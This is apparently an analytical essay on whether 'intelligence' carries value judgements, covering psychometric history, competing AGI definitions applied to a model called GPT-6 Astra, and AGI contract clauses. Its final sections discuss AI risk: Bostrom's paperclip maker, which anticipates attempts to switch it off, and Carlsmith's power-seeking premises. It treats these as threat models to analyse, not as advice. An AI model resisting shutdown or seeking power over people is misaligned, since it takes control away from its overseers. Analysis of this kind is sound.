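Cave's history begins with the idea that some people have more reason than others. Aristotle used this idea to defend the social order of his day. He held that a person without reason is a slave by nature, that men generally have more reason than women, and that inferiors are better off under a master. For most of the next two thousand years, according to Cave, Europeans valued piety above cleverness and justified rulers' power by inheritance or divine right. Aristotle's argument became useful again in the seventeenth century, when colonial powers wanted to justify conquest.

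In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first test resembling a modern IQ test. He wanted to find children who needed special education, not to rank everyone else. American psychologists in the eugenics movement, which sought to control who had children, used his test to rank people. One, Lewis Terman, predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Another, Carl Brigham, used US Army recruits' test results to rank races in a 1923 book. The book contributed to much stricter immigration laws, and Brigham later admitted that its analysis was baseless.

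Cave claims that old associations still affect how people think about AI, but takes no position on the science of general intelligence and accepts that this history does not discredit all mental testing. One of Cave's examples is a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists stated that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave objects that this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent. Psychologists who study intelligence themselves say that their tests do not measure wisdom, leadership or altruism.

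Cave also suggests that people fear superintelligence because their culture has long taught that the cleverest are entitled to rule, which leads them to expect that cleverer machines will rule them. Affluent white men, whose privileges rested on that teaching, have the most to lose, and Cave cites the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that they are the loudest voices on the subject. This may be part of the explanation, but a fear with a discreditable origin can still be justified. The standard argument for existential risk is that people might be unable to stop a superintelligence, whether or not it had a right to rule.

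### Spearman's g

Some psychologists hope to keep values out by replacing the everyday concept of intelligence with a statistic. People who do well on one mental task, such as defining words, tend to do well on others, such as repeating a string of digits. Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden factor, now called g, explains these correlations. Researchers estimate g by factor analysis, a technique for finding a few factors that could account for many correlated scores. They attribute up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to g.

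Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat two well-known objections. The first is that although factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the correlations, other causal relationships might explain them equally well. If people who run fast also tend to swim fast, they may share a general athletic gift, running may improve swimming, or people with free time may practise both. The second is circularity. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, and if that is its definition, nobody can ask whether the tests measure it well.

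A defender can avoid both objections by treating g only as shorthand for the correlations. But then g does not explain anyone's performance, and the defender still has to show why it matters. The usual answer is that test scores predict health, education and success at work. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) points out that psychologists choose these outcomes because people value them. It adds that g concerns only the most general level of ability. Researchers who study narrower abilities, such as working memory, still disagree about how many there are and how to distinguish them.

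The objections about causes and circularity do not show that g embeds ethical values. A mistaken inference about causes is a scientific error, and correcting it takes better evidence. The point about valued outcomes better supports the thick-concept argument, because it shows that values partly determine which statistics count as a measure of intelligence.

Designing a test for machines also requires deciding which abilities to measure and how much weight to give each. SuperGLUE, a test of language ability, averages a system's scores on eight tasks that its designers chose and weighted equally. HELM, a later test, includes the detection of abusive language, and its designers openly described their selection as a judgement about what matters to society.

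### The instrumentality thesis

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find another value choice in definitions like Bostrom's and Legg and Hutter's. They call it the instrumentality thesis, which holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has and is separate from judging which ends are worth pursuing. In their view, this prepares the way for machines that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question those goals, whereas a broader definition would encourage people to imagine machines that dissent. They ask whether we want machines that are "completely subservient" or machines that help people decide what is worth doing.

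They also write that Bostrom calls this view the orthogonality thesis. But that thesis is about which combinations of skill and goals are possible, while the instrumentality thesis is only about what "intelligence" means.

The charge of favouring obedience is hard to sustain against Bostrom. He uses his definition to warn people about machines, and his paperclip maker is not obedient, since it anticipates attempts to switch it off. Describing a capacity is also different from recommending it, just as a doctor can define virulence as a germ's power to cause disease without being in favour of disease.

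The charge is stronger when engineers use a definition as a target. An agent scores lower on Legg and Hutter's formula if it turns down a reward it judges worthless, so a laboratory that trained its systems to score highly would be training them not to refuse such rewards.

Encouraging dissent has its own dangers, since a machine that forms its own view of what matters may form a bad one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not explain how anyone would check the machine's judgement, but they suggest that judgements about ends should come from democratic debate. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a kind of social intelligence. Citizens bring conflicting interests into the open, debate them, try a solution and revise it if it works badly. On this account, examining ends is part of intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to a community. The account is therefore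 compatible with building machines that cannot question their goals, provided that people can question and change those goals.

### Performance and its audience

Attard-Frost, in *Queering intelligence*, defines intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance". Under this definition, an activity that processes information counts as intelligent when somebody measures it in a particular setting and finds it good by some standard. Attard-Frost argues that even Legg and Hutter's definition depends on values and measurement, since an agent must have goals and somebody must judge how well it achieves them.

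Attard-Frost's main example is a customer service chatbot. Engineers would usually ask how well it processes language, learns from past conversations and adapts to new queries. Attard-Frost would also consider the values and abilities of the customers, the designers and everyone else who shapes the setting where it works. A company that wants short conversations and a customer who wants a refund could then reasonably judge the same conversation differently.

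Attard-Frost finds unstated standards for intelligence in the work of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who remarked that trying to make a machine enjoy a dessert would be idiotic. Attard-Frost takes this as a sign that Turing expected intelligent activity to be economically useful, and asks whether the machine's eating would become intelligent if a food company employed it as a taster. The question is a good one, but Turing's remark is weak evidence of what he meant by intelligence, because it concerns whether the machine would be worth building, not whether it would be intelligent.

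The account works better for military AI, another of Attard-Frost's examples. Automating a decision may look intelligent to someone who wants to destroy an enemy efficiently, but stupid to someone who worries that the process will become too fast and complex for people to control. The two may agree about everything the system does. So "this system is intelligent" is incomplete until the speaker supplies a standard. Whether the system meets that standard is then a matter of fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the account, admit that it may make systems in different settings harder to compare.

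### What people infer from "intelligent"

If "intelligent" expresses approval, people who learn only that a machine is intelligent might also think better of it in other ways. Myers and Everett tested something close to this. In their five main studies, British adults recruited online read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, then answered questions about him or it. The estimates below are in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

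| Study | Participants | What they read | Effect of higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Experts rate the agent very high or very low in intelligence, or in morality | Higher ratings of morality for both Tom and OmegaAI |
| 1b | 739 | A breakthrough greatly increases the agent's intelligence, or its morality | Morality up by about 0.2 for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI |
| 2a | 353 | The agent is very good or very bad at achieving its goals | Higher ratings of moral competence and moral motivation |
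| 2b | 362 | A breakthrough makes the agent much better at achieving its goals | Competence up by about 2.4 for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI; motivation up by about 0.8 and 1.8 |
| 3 | 365 | The same kind of breakthrough; participants say how much the agent would change | Participants expected competence and motivation to rise |

Myers and Everett use "moral competence" to mean knowing people's moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out well or badly, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. People can reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to have more of this competence. Moral motivation means wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair, and under the orthogonality thesis, people have no reason to expect intelligence to produce it.

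The last three studies are the most relevant to definitions because participants were told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's sense. They still expected a more intelligent agent to care more about others, so giving them a technical definition was evidently not enough to stop them from drawing moral conclusions.

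This does not show that the word "intelligence" itself conveys approval, because no group read the same descriptions without it. Participants may have been relying on a belief that clever agents tend to behave well. Myers and Everett doubt that a simple halo effect, in which one good impression spreads to everything else, can explain their results. In Study 1b, for instance, a boost to morality raised perceived intelligence by more than a boost to intelligence raised perceived morality.

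The danger ratings are also evidence against the idea that "intelligent" is simply praise. In Study 3, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, although the effect on danger varied across the studies. Myers and Everett also cite earlier research in which people associated immorality with superhuman mental ability gained through brain technology. The studies are good evidence that people infer good motives from a machine's intelligence, but weaker evidence that approval is part of the meaning of "intelligent".

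### Sternberg and Stanovich

Psychologists also disagree about how much the word "intelligence" should cover. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) starts from the common definition of intelligence as adaptation to the environment and doubts that general intelligence (g) is the best way to capture it. Sternberg proposes "adaptive intelligence", the ability to adapt to, shape and select environments with good results for oneself, others and the world.

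Adaptive intelligence is an explicitly evaluative concept. According to an article in the education magazine Kappan, a good answer on a test of adaptive intelligence should promote a common good over both the short and the long term, balance one's own interests against other people's, and bring in positive ethical values. Unlike answers on an ordinary intelligence test, such answers are not generally right or wrong. Sternberg (2021), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, justifies the change by arguing that the prevailing idea of intelligence may have helped technology to advance but has also accelerated climate change, pollution and inequality.

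The psychologist Keith Stanovich agrees that IQ tests leave out much of what matters, but he would call the missing abilities rationality rather than intelligence. In his sense, rational people hold beliefs that fit the evidence and act appropriately given those beliefs and their goals. Psychologists can test both abilities with questions that ordinary IQ tests don't include. These questions check whether people are overconfident, whether they ignore how common something is when they estimate its probability, and whether their preferences change when someone rewords the options.

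Stanovich thinks that broad definitions of intelligence mostly borrow the word's prestige. Saying that a dancer has "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence" adds little to saying that she moves very well, except that it gives dancing the same status as doing well at school. Stanovich also thinks this strategy backfires, because people associate "intelligence" with IQ more than with anything else, so each new use of the word as a compliment makes IQ seem more important. If rationality had a separate name, people could value it in its own right and would be less surprised when people with high IQs do foolish things.

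Both sides treat "intelligence" as a label worth having, which supports the view that it carries approval in ordinary use. Stanovich has the better case for predicting behaviour. If a single score combined reasoning ability with concern for the common good, a low score could belong to a kind person who reasons badly or to a brilliant person who cares about nobody, and anyone predicting what they would do would need to know which. Sternberg's definition is more useful to a school deciding what to encourage.

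The two vocabularies also classify the paperclip maker differently. It has no adaptive intelligence, because its success is a disaster for everyone else. By Stanovich's definition, however, it could be extremely rational, since it holds accurate beliefs and acts well given its goal. Bostrom's "intelligence" is therefore close to Stanovich's "rationality", so the meaning of "intelligence" can easily shift in an argument that moves between psychology and AI.

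### Choosing what to measure

Values can decide what an intelligence test measures without making the score a matter of opinion, and the critics largely accept this. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li write that ethical values should help researchers decide which tasks to include and what makes a test valid, but that researchers should then judge the results only by standards that concern truth.

According to what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, the consequences of a mistake should affect how much evidence people demand. Suppose an evaluator is checking whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon. Wrongly declaring the system harmless would be much worse than wrongly raising an alarm, so the evaluator should want strong evidence before ruling out the danger. The possible harm is an ethical reason to run more tests, but it does not change what the system can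 do.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also use "ethical values" very broadly, to cover any consideration about which actions are worth taking or which outcomes are worth bringing about. By that standard, an astronomer deciding which star to observe is making an ethical choice, so measures of intelligence are no more value-laden than measures of a star's light.

Their best answer is that measuring people's intelligence can change them, whereas an astronomer's ranking does not change the stars. If teachers expect little of some pupils, those pupils may lose interest, learn less and do worse on the next test, which then seems to confirm the low expectation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think something similar can happen in AI research, where a popular test attracts money and effort to the kinds of system that do well on it. They note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE,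 involved matching sequences of text. They ask, but do not answer, how far this helped transformers, the design behind today's language models, to displace rival designs. The success of transformers at so many other tasks suggests their abilities were not just a product of the test. But the general point is sound, and it gives people who design influential measures a responsibility that the astronomer does not have.

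### A descriptive account

The thick-concept argument would be weaker if someone could say what intelligence is without praising it. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, tries to do this for scientists who study animals, people and machines. The account must not favour any species, any origin or any internal mechanism, so it refers only to behaviour. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough,

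- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in light of past experience.

The critics say nobody can avoid evaluation, and "appropriate" or "appropriately" does appear in every line. Coelho Mollo, however, judges appropriateness by the system's own needs and goals, so an octopus that works out how to open a jar and eat the crab inside has behaved appropriately, whatever an observer thinks of it. This is evaluation in the sense that a chess move can be good for White. It implies no moral approval, so the paperclip maker would count as intelligent too.

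The account still requires choices. Coelho Mollo admits that "often enough" is vague, and would decide where intelligence begins by asking which boundary is most useful in research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond to similar appeals to usefulness by asking whom the definition is useful for. Here it is fairly clearly useful for scientists who want to compare, say, crows with robots. Their interest in such comparisons is a value, but mainly one about knowledge. So a measure of intelligence need not contain an ethical judgement about which behaviour is desirable, although deciding to use it on people or machines may involve one.

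Coelho Mollo's account also does not produce a single ranking. Behaviour can be more or less general and more or less flexible, but the account has no rule for combining these into one score, whereas Legg and Hutter need weights to produce theirs. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against measuring intelligence on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes to show great insight and make bizarre mistakes in the same area. If they are right, there is little scientific basis for the practice that Cave's history is largely about, ranking people and machines on one scale. Any claim that a machine is more intelligent than people would then have to specify the abilities being compared.

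### What changing the word would change

Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, argues that teachers should avoid the word "intelligence" much as they avoid "stupid". Schools and universities use intelligence tests to select students and to decide who needs support. Gatley thinks they could do both by measuring what a student can do at a particular time, without judging the student's general character. Cave does not go so far, and calls abandoning the word quixotic. Gatley's proposal is limited to education, where students can hear the label and be discouraged by it.

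A machine's abilities do not depend on whether people call it superintelligent, so a value judgement in that word is not evidence that the machine will be weak or that its goals will be harmless.

The critics can reply that labels affect the people who build, buy and supervise machines, and Myers and Everett's results support this reply. In Study 2b, the boost in intelligence greatly increased trust in OmegaAI but had no clear effect on trust in Tom. If people behave as they answered, calling a system intelligent could lead them to supervise it less, and a dangerous system would then do more harm.

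Deciding what to measure also gives some people power over others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think openness alone can remedy this, because even if experts list all their assumptions, most people lack the technical knowledge to work out what a different definition would have implied. They therefore want the people AI will affect to help decide what to measure, through methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary citizens debates an issue. They accept that experts would remain indispensable. An assembly could reasonably decide that tests should cover caring for the sick as well as writing software, but finding out whether a machine can do either would still take an experiment.

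## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Many arguments about machine intelligence now use the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg, who co-developed the Legg-Hutter formula, suggested the same phrase to researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities.

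The term "artificial general intelligence" has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can decide whether a capability claim is true. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent" model. A table in the same announcement lists its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as 61.2, while three models from rival Anthropic score between 62.1 and 65.7. The two statements are compatible only if "intelligent" means something other than a high score on that index.

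Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement. Most leave open which people the machine has to match, which tasks it has to do, how much help it may have and how much each task counts. Astra is a good test case because its results are so uneven.

### Task performance

The simplest definitions require a machine to do mental tasks as well as people do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's version, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and a Microsoft description that mentions all tasks. A machine could satisfy "most" and fail "all", and neither version specifies which humans the machine must match.

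Astra does extremely well on hard exams and well-defined research problems. It scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 96 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. A second proof improved part of an estimate of unusually large gaps between primes, which nobody had done in more than 80 years.

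Its scores are lower on some practical work. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so these results do not show whether people would do better.

Whoever makes the claim usually chooses the tasks, and a company whose model is strong in mathematics benefits from a list with many mathematical tasks. The scores are facts, but deciding which tasks matter is a value judgement. High scores may also reflect preparation. Gignac and Szodorai (*Defining intelligence*, 2024) reserve "intelligence" for success at novel goals and call success at practised ones achievement or expertise. By that standard, the theorems about primes are better evidence than the exam scores, because nobody could have shown Astra the answers beforehand.

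### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Evidence that a model can do someone's job is harder to get than an exam score. Huxiu gives the example of a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on rent and approved time off indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

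How bad that result is depends on which people it is compared with. An experienced shopkeeper would probably have done better, but many new shops run by people also lose money. The charter does not specify whether a machine has to outperform the best worker in an occupation, the average one or the one an employer could hire.

It also does not specify how reliable the machine must be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer might accept 50% for first drafts of advertisements and reject even 80% for drug prescriptions. How much failure to tolerate depends on who suffers from the mistakes, so it is a value judgement that testing the machine cannot settle.

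Another value judgement is how much each job counts. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". His test, as Fletcher and Khan describe it, is whether employers would hire a machine, without knowing it was one, for half of all jobs weighted by money. In an economy of nine carers who earn $20,000 each and one fund manager who earns $200,000, a machine that could do only the fund manager's job would pass, because that job accounts for 53 per cent of the pay despite being only one job in ten. The test gives no weight to unpaid work such as caring for a relative.

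A few test scores and a single shop cover too little of the economy to settle whether Astra meets the charter's definition. Aguilera Briones observes that OpenAI could gain from either verdict. Saying that AGI has arrived helps to raise money, and saying that it hasn't can delay regulation. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to apply the definition, but it isn't evidence that the definition is wrong.

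### Levels of depth and breadth

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle, rather than setting a single threshold. The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and they correspond to percentiles of human performance. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, and the first large language models handled a wide range but not very well.

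People who care mainly about breadth can say that AGI arrived years ago. Musser reports this view in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, citing Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks a machine that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. DeepMind's stricter framework rated the language models of its time "Emerging AGI" and reserved the usual meaning of AGI for the next level, "Competent AGI".

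Astra's level is hard to determine because the framework describes what good tests would be like but does not supply them. Astra's mathematical ability probably belongs near the top of the scale. Its score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench is harder to place, because nobody can convert it into a percentile without human scores. Astra is probably above the bottom level, but a firm answer also requires a rule for combining strong and weak areas.

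DeepMind's framework grades autonomy separately from ability, while OpenAI's charter includes high autonomy in its definition. A system that answered every question very well but never acted without a prompt could therefore reach a high level in DeepMind's framework and not meet the charter's definition. Leaving autonomy out of the main rating is reasonable for someone who wants to measure ability, but less so for someone worried about what the system might do unsupervised.

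DeepMind also builds the kind of system its framework rates. A scale with many steps lets a laboratory report progress without declaring that AGI has arrived. That may suit the laboratory, but the scale also gives everyone else more information than a yes or no would.

### A profile of mental abilities

A 2025 proposal with 33 authors defines AGI as a machine that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten broad domains of mental ability, such as memory and reasoning. It takes these domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model that psychologists use in testing people. The machine must match the adult in every domain. If the adult scored 100 in each, a machine that scored 150 in nine and 10 in memory would average 136 but would not count as AGI.

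The systems of 2025 were strong on tasks that relied on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Astra scores at least 96 per cent on a test of finding items in very long texts, but the test measures memory within a single conversation. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work.

Whether this amounts to long-term memory depends on how much help the test allows. A person who could recall last week only by reading a diary would do badly on a human memory test. Huxiu adds that when Astra invents a notation for one task, it does not reuse it in the next. Astra therefore probably still falls short on long-term memory, unless the testers count its notes as part of Astra.

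The comparison with a well-educated adult is more precise than one with "humans", but it favours the abilities that schools teach and tests measure. It is also unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine. The authors include people from AI laboratories and safety organisations. Aguilera Briones finds no documented financial interest in either verdict, but the authors decide how to adapt the human tests and weight the domains.

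### Efficiency in learning new skills

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from that practice. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000, the quicker one is more intelligent by this measure.

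Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

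In the standard set-up, Astra has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other set-up uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long conversations. There, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its standard score at any effort level. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that the company's products already use these features. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a future AGI should manage without them. Buyers of the product will care more about the higher score, though people comparing models from different companies will prefer the lower one.

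ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the second-best player originally set the baseline, which was so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who finished a level, which excludes everyone who gave up. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels.

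How efficient a system appears depends on which resource is counted. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,470 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per attempted game that ARC Prize paid its testers before bonuses. The test counts actions, which covers only the practice Astra had within each game and leaves out everything it learned in training. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Chollet's definition takes prior experience into account, so the test measures only part of what the definition describes.

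ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games are narrow and have fixed rules, unlike most of life. ARC Prize designs tests of the gap between AI and AGI, which may give it an interest in finding that a gap remains. But it said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not add this condition after seeing the result.

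### A framework for judging the definitions

The paper that supplies the five families also offers a way to assess them. Aguilera Briones rates a definition high, partial or low on each of five questions:

- Could independent judges apply it and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth, in a way that nobody can adjust after seeing how a system performs?
- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
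- Does it specify the people, or other standard, for comparison?
- Will the same rule give comparable results over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who may change the rule. The psychometric and learning definitions rate highest, with three high ratings and two partial ones each. Task performance gets a partial rating on who wrote the definition and a low one on the other four questions. The ratings concern how well a definition would serve as a public standard, so a low one does not mean the definition is false.

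Aguilera Briones then tests a strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passes only under task performance. The claim borrows its human standard from the psychometric definition but drops the requirement to match the whole profile. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of the results look different for Astra:

| Family | The strong claim, on evidence from 2024–25 | Astra, on evidence from late 2026 |
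|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Can pass if the choice of tasks is favourable | The same, with much stronger results |
| Economically valuable work | Undecided | Still undecided |
| Levels | Below "Competent AGI" | Probably above "Emerging", exact level unclear |
| Psychometric profile | Fails | Probably fails on lasting memory |
| Learning efficiency | Fails | Beats the human baseline in games; wider ability unproven |

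The last row has changed most. Aguilera Briones relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test. OpenAI reports 95 per cent for Astra.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges other limits of the framework. The paper includes a sixth position, close to the thick-concept argument, that sets no threshold on principle and so gives no verdict. One person also chose the definitions, wrote the strong claim and did all the scoring, and nobody has checked whether other judges would give the same ratings, so the ratings are best read as one informed opinion. The diagnosis of the strong claim is more secure, because anyone can check that the claim uses a demanding comparison and an easy requirement.

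### General at what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. The main proof considers a system that can translate but cannot cook. It passes a test made up only of translation and fails one made up only of cooking, so no verdict holds for every mix of tasks. Scores under Legg and Hutter's formula likewise depend on the choice of reference machine.

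Majumdar also argues that a slight change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks and now succeeds on all of them. Replacing 6 per cent of the tasks with ones it cannot do would disqualify it. Majumdar says that an "arbitrarily small" change is enough, but the proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5 per cent. A system well above the threshold can still pass after a smaller change. The result is a good reason to ask how close a system came to failing, as well as whether it passed.

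In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as average performance across the tasks in an environment. They think evaluators can do without two common assumptions, that a fixed list of tasks will stay representative and that a single hidden trait explains success. In their example, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second trains one only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that fits all three sports. The example illustrates the assumptions, but it doesn't refute the third engineer's approach, because they stipulate that the sports make incompatible demands.

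Their evidence is that scores on intelligence-style tests poorly predict which models people prefer or which do well at practical tasks. In a recent example from OpenAI's own table, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, less than half of Astra's lower result, yet ranks above Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only the easiest. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which divides 1 by the spread of a system's successes over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The second can do everything the first can and more, but the formula as written rates it only an eighth as general because its successes are more spread out. The simple average avoids this problem, but someone still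 has to choose the tasks, even when "intelligence" is replaced with "generality", which sounds less like praise.

### Contracts that depend on a definition

Until recently, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. Under terms announced in October 2025, those rights lasted until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel of experts verified the declaration. Fletcher and Khan also cite leaked documents in which the two companies tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. That standard measures profit rather than ability, so a mediocre product that sold well enough would meet it even if a brilliant one given away for free did not.

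The companies have since changed the terms. According to Willison (2026), they still said on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets this as the end of the AGI clause. The published terms support his interpretation, although Aguilera Briones notes that they do not specify whether the expert panel keeps any role.

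After the change, OpenAI could talk about AGI with far fewer consequences. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing for Astra, at which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

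Another agreement may still depend on the term. In February 2026, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that part of Amazon's planned investment might depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or listing its shares. GeekWire later examined the filings, which describe an event that obliges Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. The companies redacted the definition of that event, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is AGI or, if it is, which definition of AGI applies.

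Fletcher and Khan recount that Elon Musk claimed, in court filings against OpenAI, that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI. The claim mattered commercially because Microsoft's rights were not supposed to extend to AGI.

Rules can refer to particular abilities instead of AGI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI says that Astra meets it. The released version therefore refuses some advanced hacking tasks, and nobody first had to decide whether Astra was AGI. A law could work the same way, for example by requiring safeguards on any system that can break into well-defended computers. Someone would still have to set the threshold, and for Astra, OpenAI set and applied its own.

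### If everyone states a definition

Having many definitions arguably does no harm as long as people say which one they are using. Economists publish several unemployment rates, and few people worry about which is the real one. Majumdar's argument supports this view, since a claim about AGI becomes definite once the speaker specifies the tasks and conditions. ARC Prize now does this by publishing Astra's scores in both set-ups with clear labels.

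However, people tend to leave out the labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8 per cent came from the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the comparison exaggerated an improvement that was real and very large. This mistake happened even though the conditions for both scores were public, whereas Amazon's milestone is not public.

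The reply works well for research, where two laboratories can report results under different definitions and readers can compare them. It works less well for a contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives, because the text needs a single definition and the people it binds may want different ones.

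## The risk argument without the word intelligence

A reader can test whether an argument about AI depends on the word "intelligence" by replacing the word with a description of what the machine can do and checking whether the argument still works.

### The substitution test

A definition of intelligence that includes good goals excludes machines that have the same abilities but may not have good goals. Those machines need a name, preferably an invented one that implies neither praise nor alarm. A machine is a "dax" if it is at least as good as the paperclip maker at forecasting, negotiating, designing machinery, improving its own software and anticipating attempts to switch it off. The definition does not depend on the machine's goals, understanding or wisdom.

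Anyone who uses that definition to argue that AI is safe must now show that every dax would have good goals, perhaps by defending convergent morality. The open questions are whether a dax with harmful goals can exist and whether anyone is likely to build one.

The test also exposes a weak argument made by people who define intelligence as goal achievement. "Intelligence is only skill at achieving goals, so a superintelligent machine could want anything" becomes "A dax is a machine with certain skills, so a dax could want anything." The second version is plainly weak, because a definition can leave out facts about the thing it defines. The definition of a lorry does not mention brakes, but lorries have them because manufacturers fit them. The goals of a dax would likewise depend on how developers made it.

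A carelessly defined substitute for "intelligence" can assume the disputed conclusion again. If only machines that were impossible to switch off counted as daxes, nobody could control a dax, but this would be true only by definition.

### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a version of the risk argument that hardly uses the word. Carlsmith takes "intelligence" as shorthand for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, says that "very little will rest on the term", and invites readers who object to it to substitute the list. The argument is about systems with three properties:

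- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. It could work out, for example, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

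AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is planning in this sense only if it uses the plan to advance an objective.

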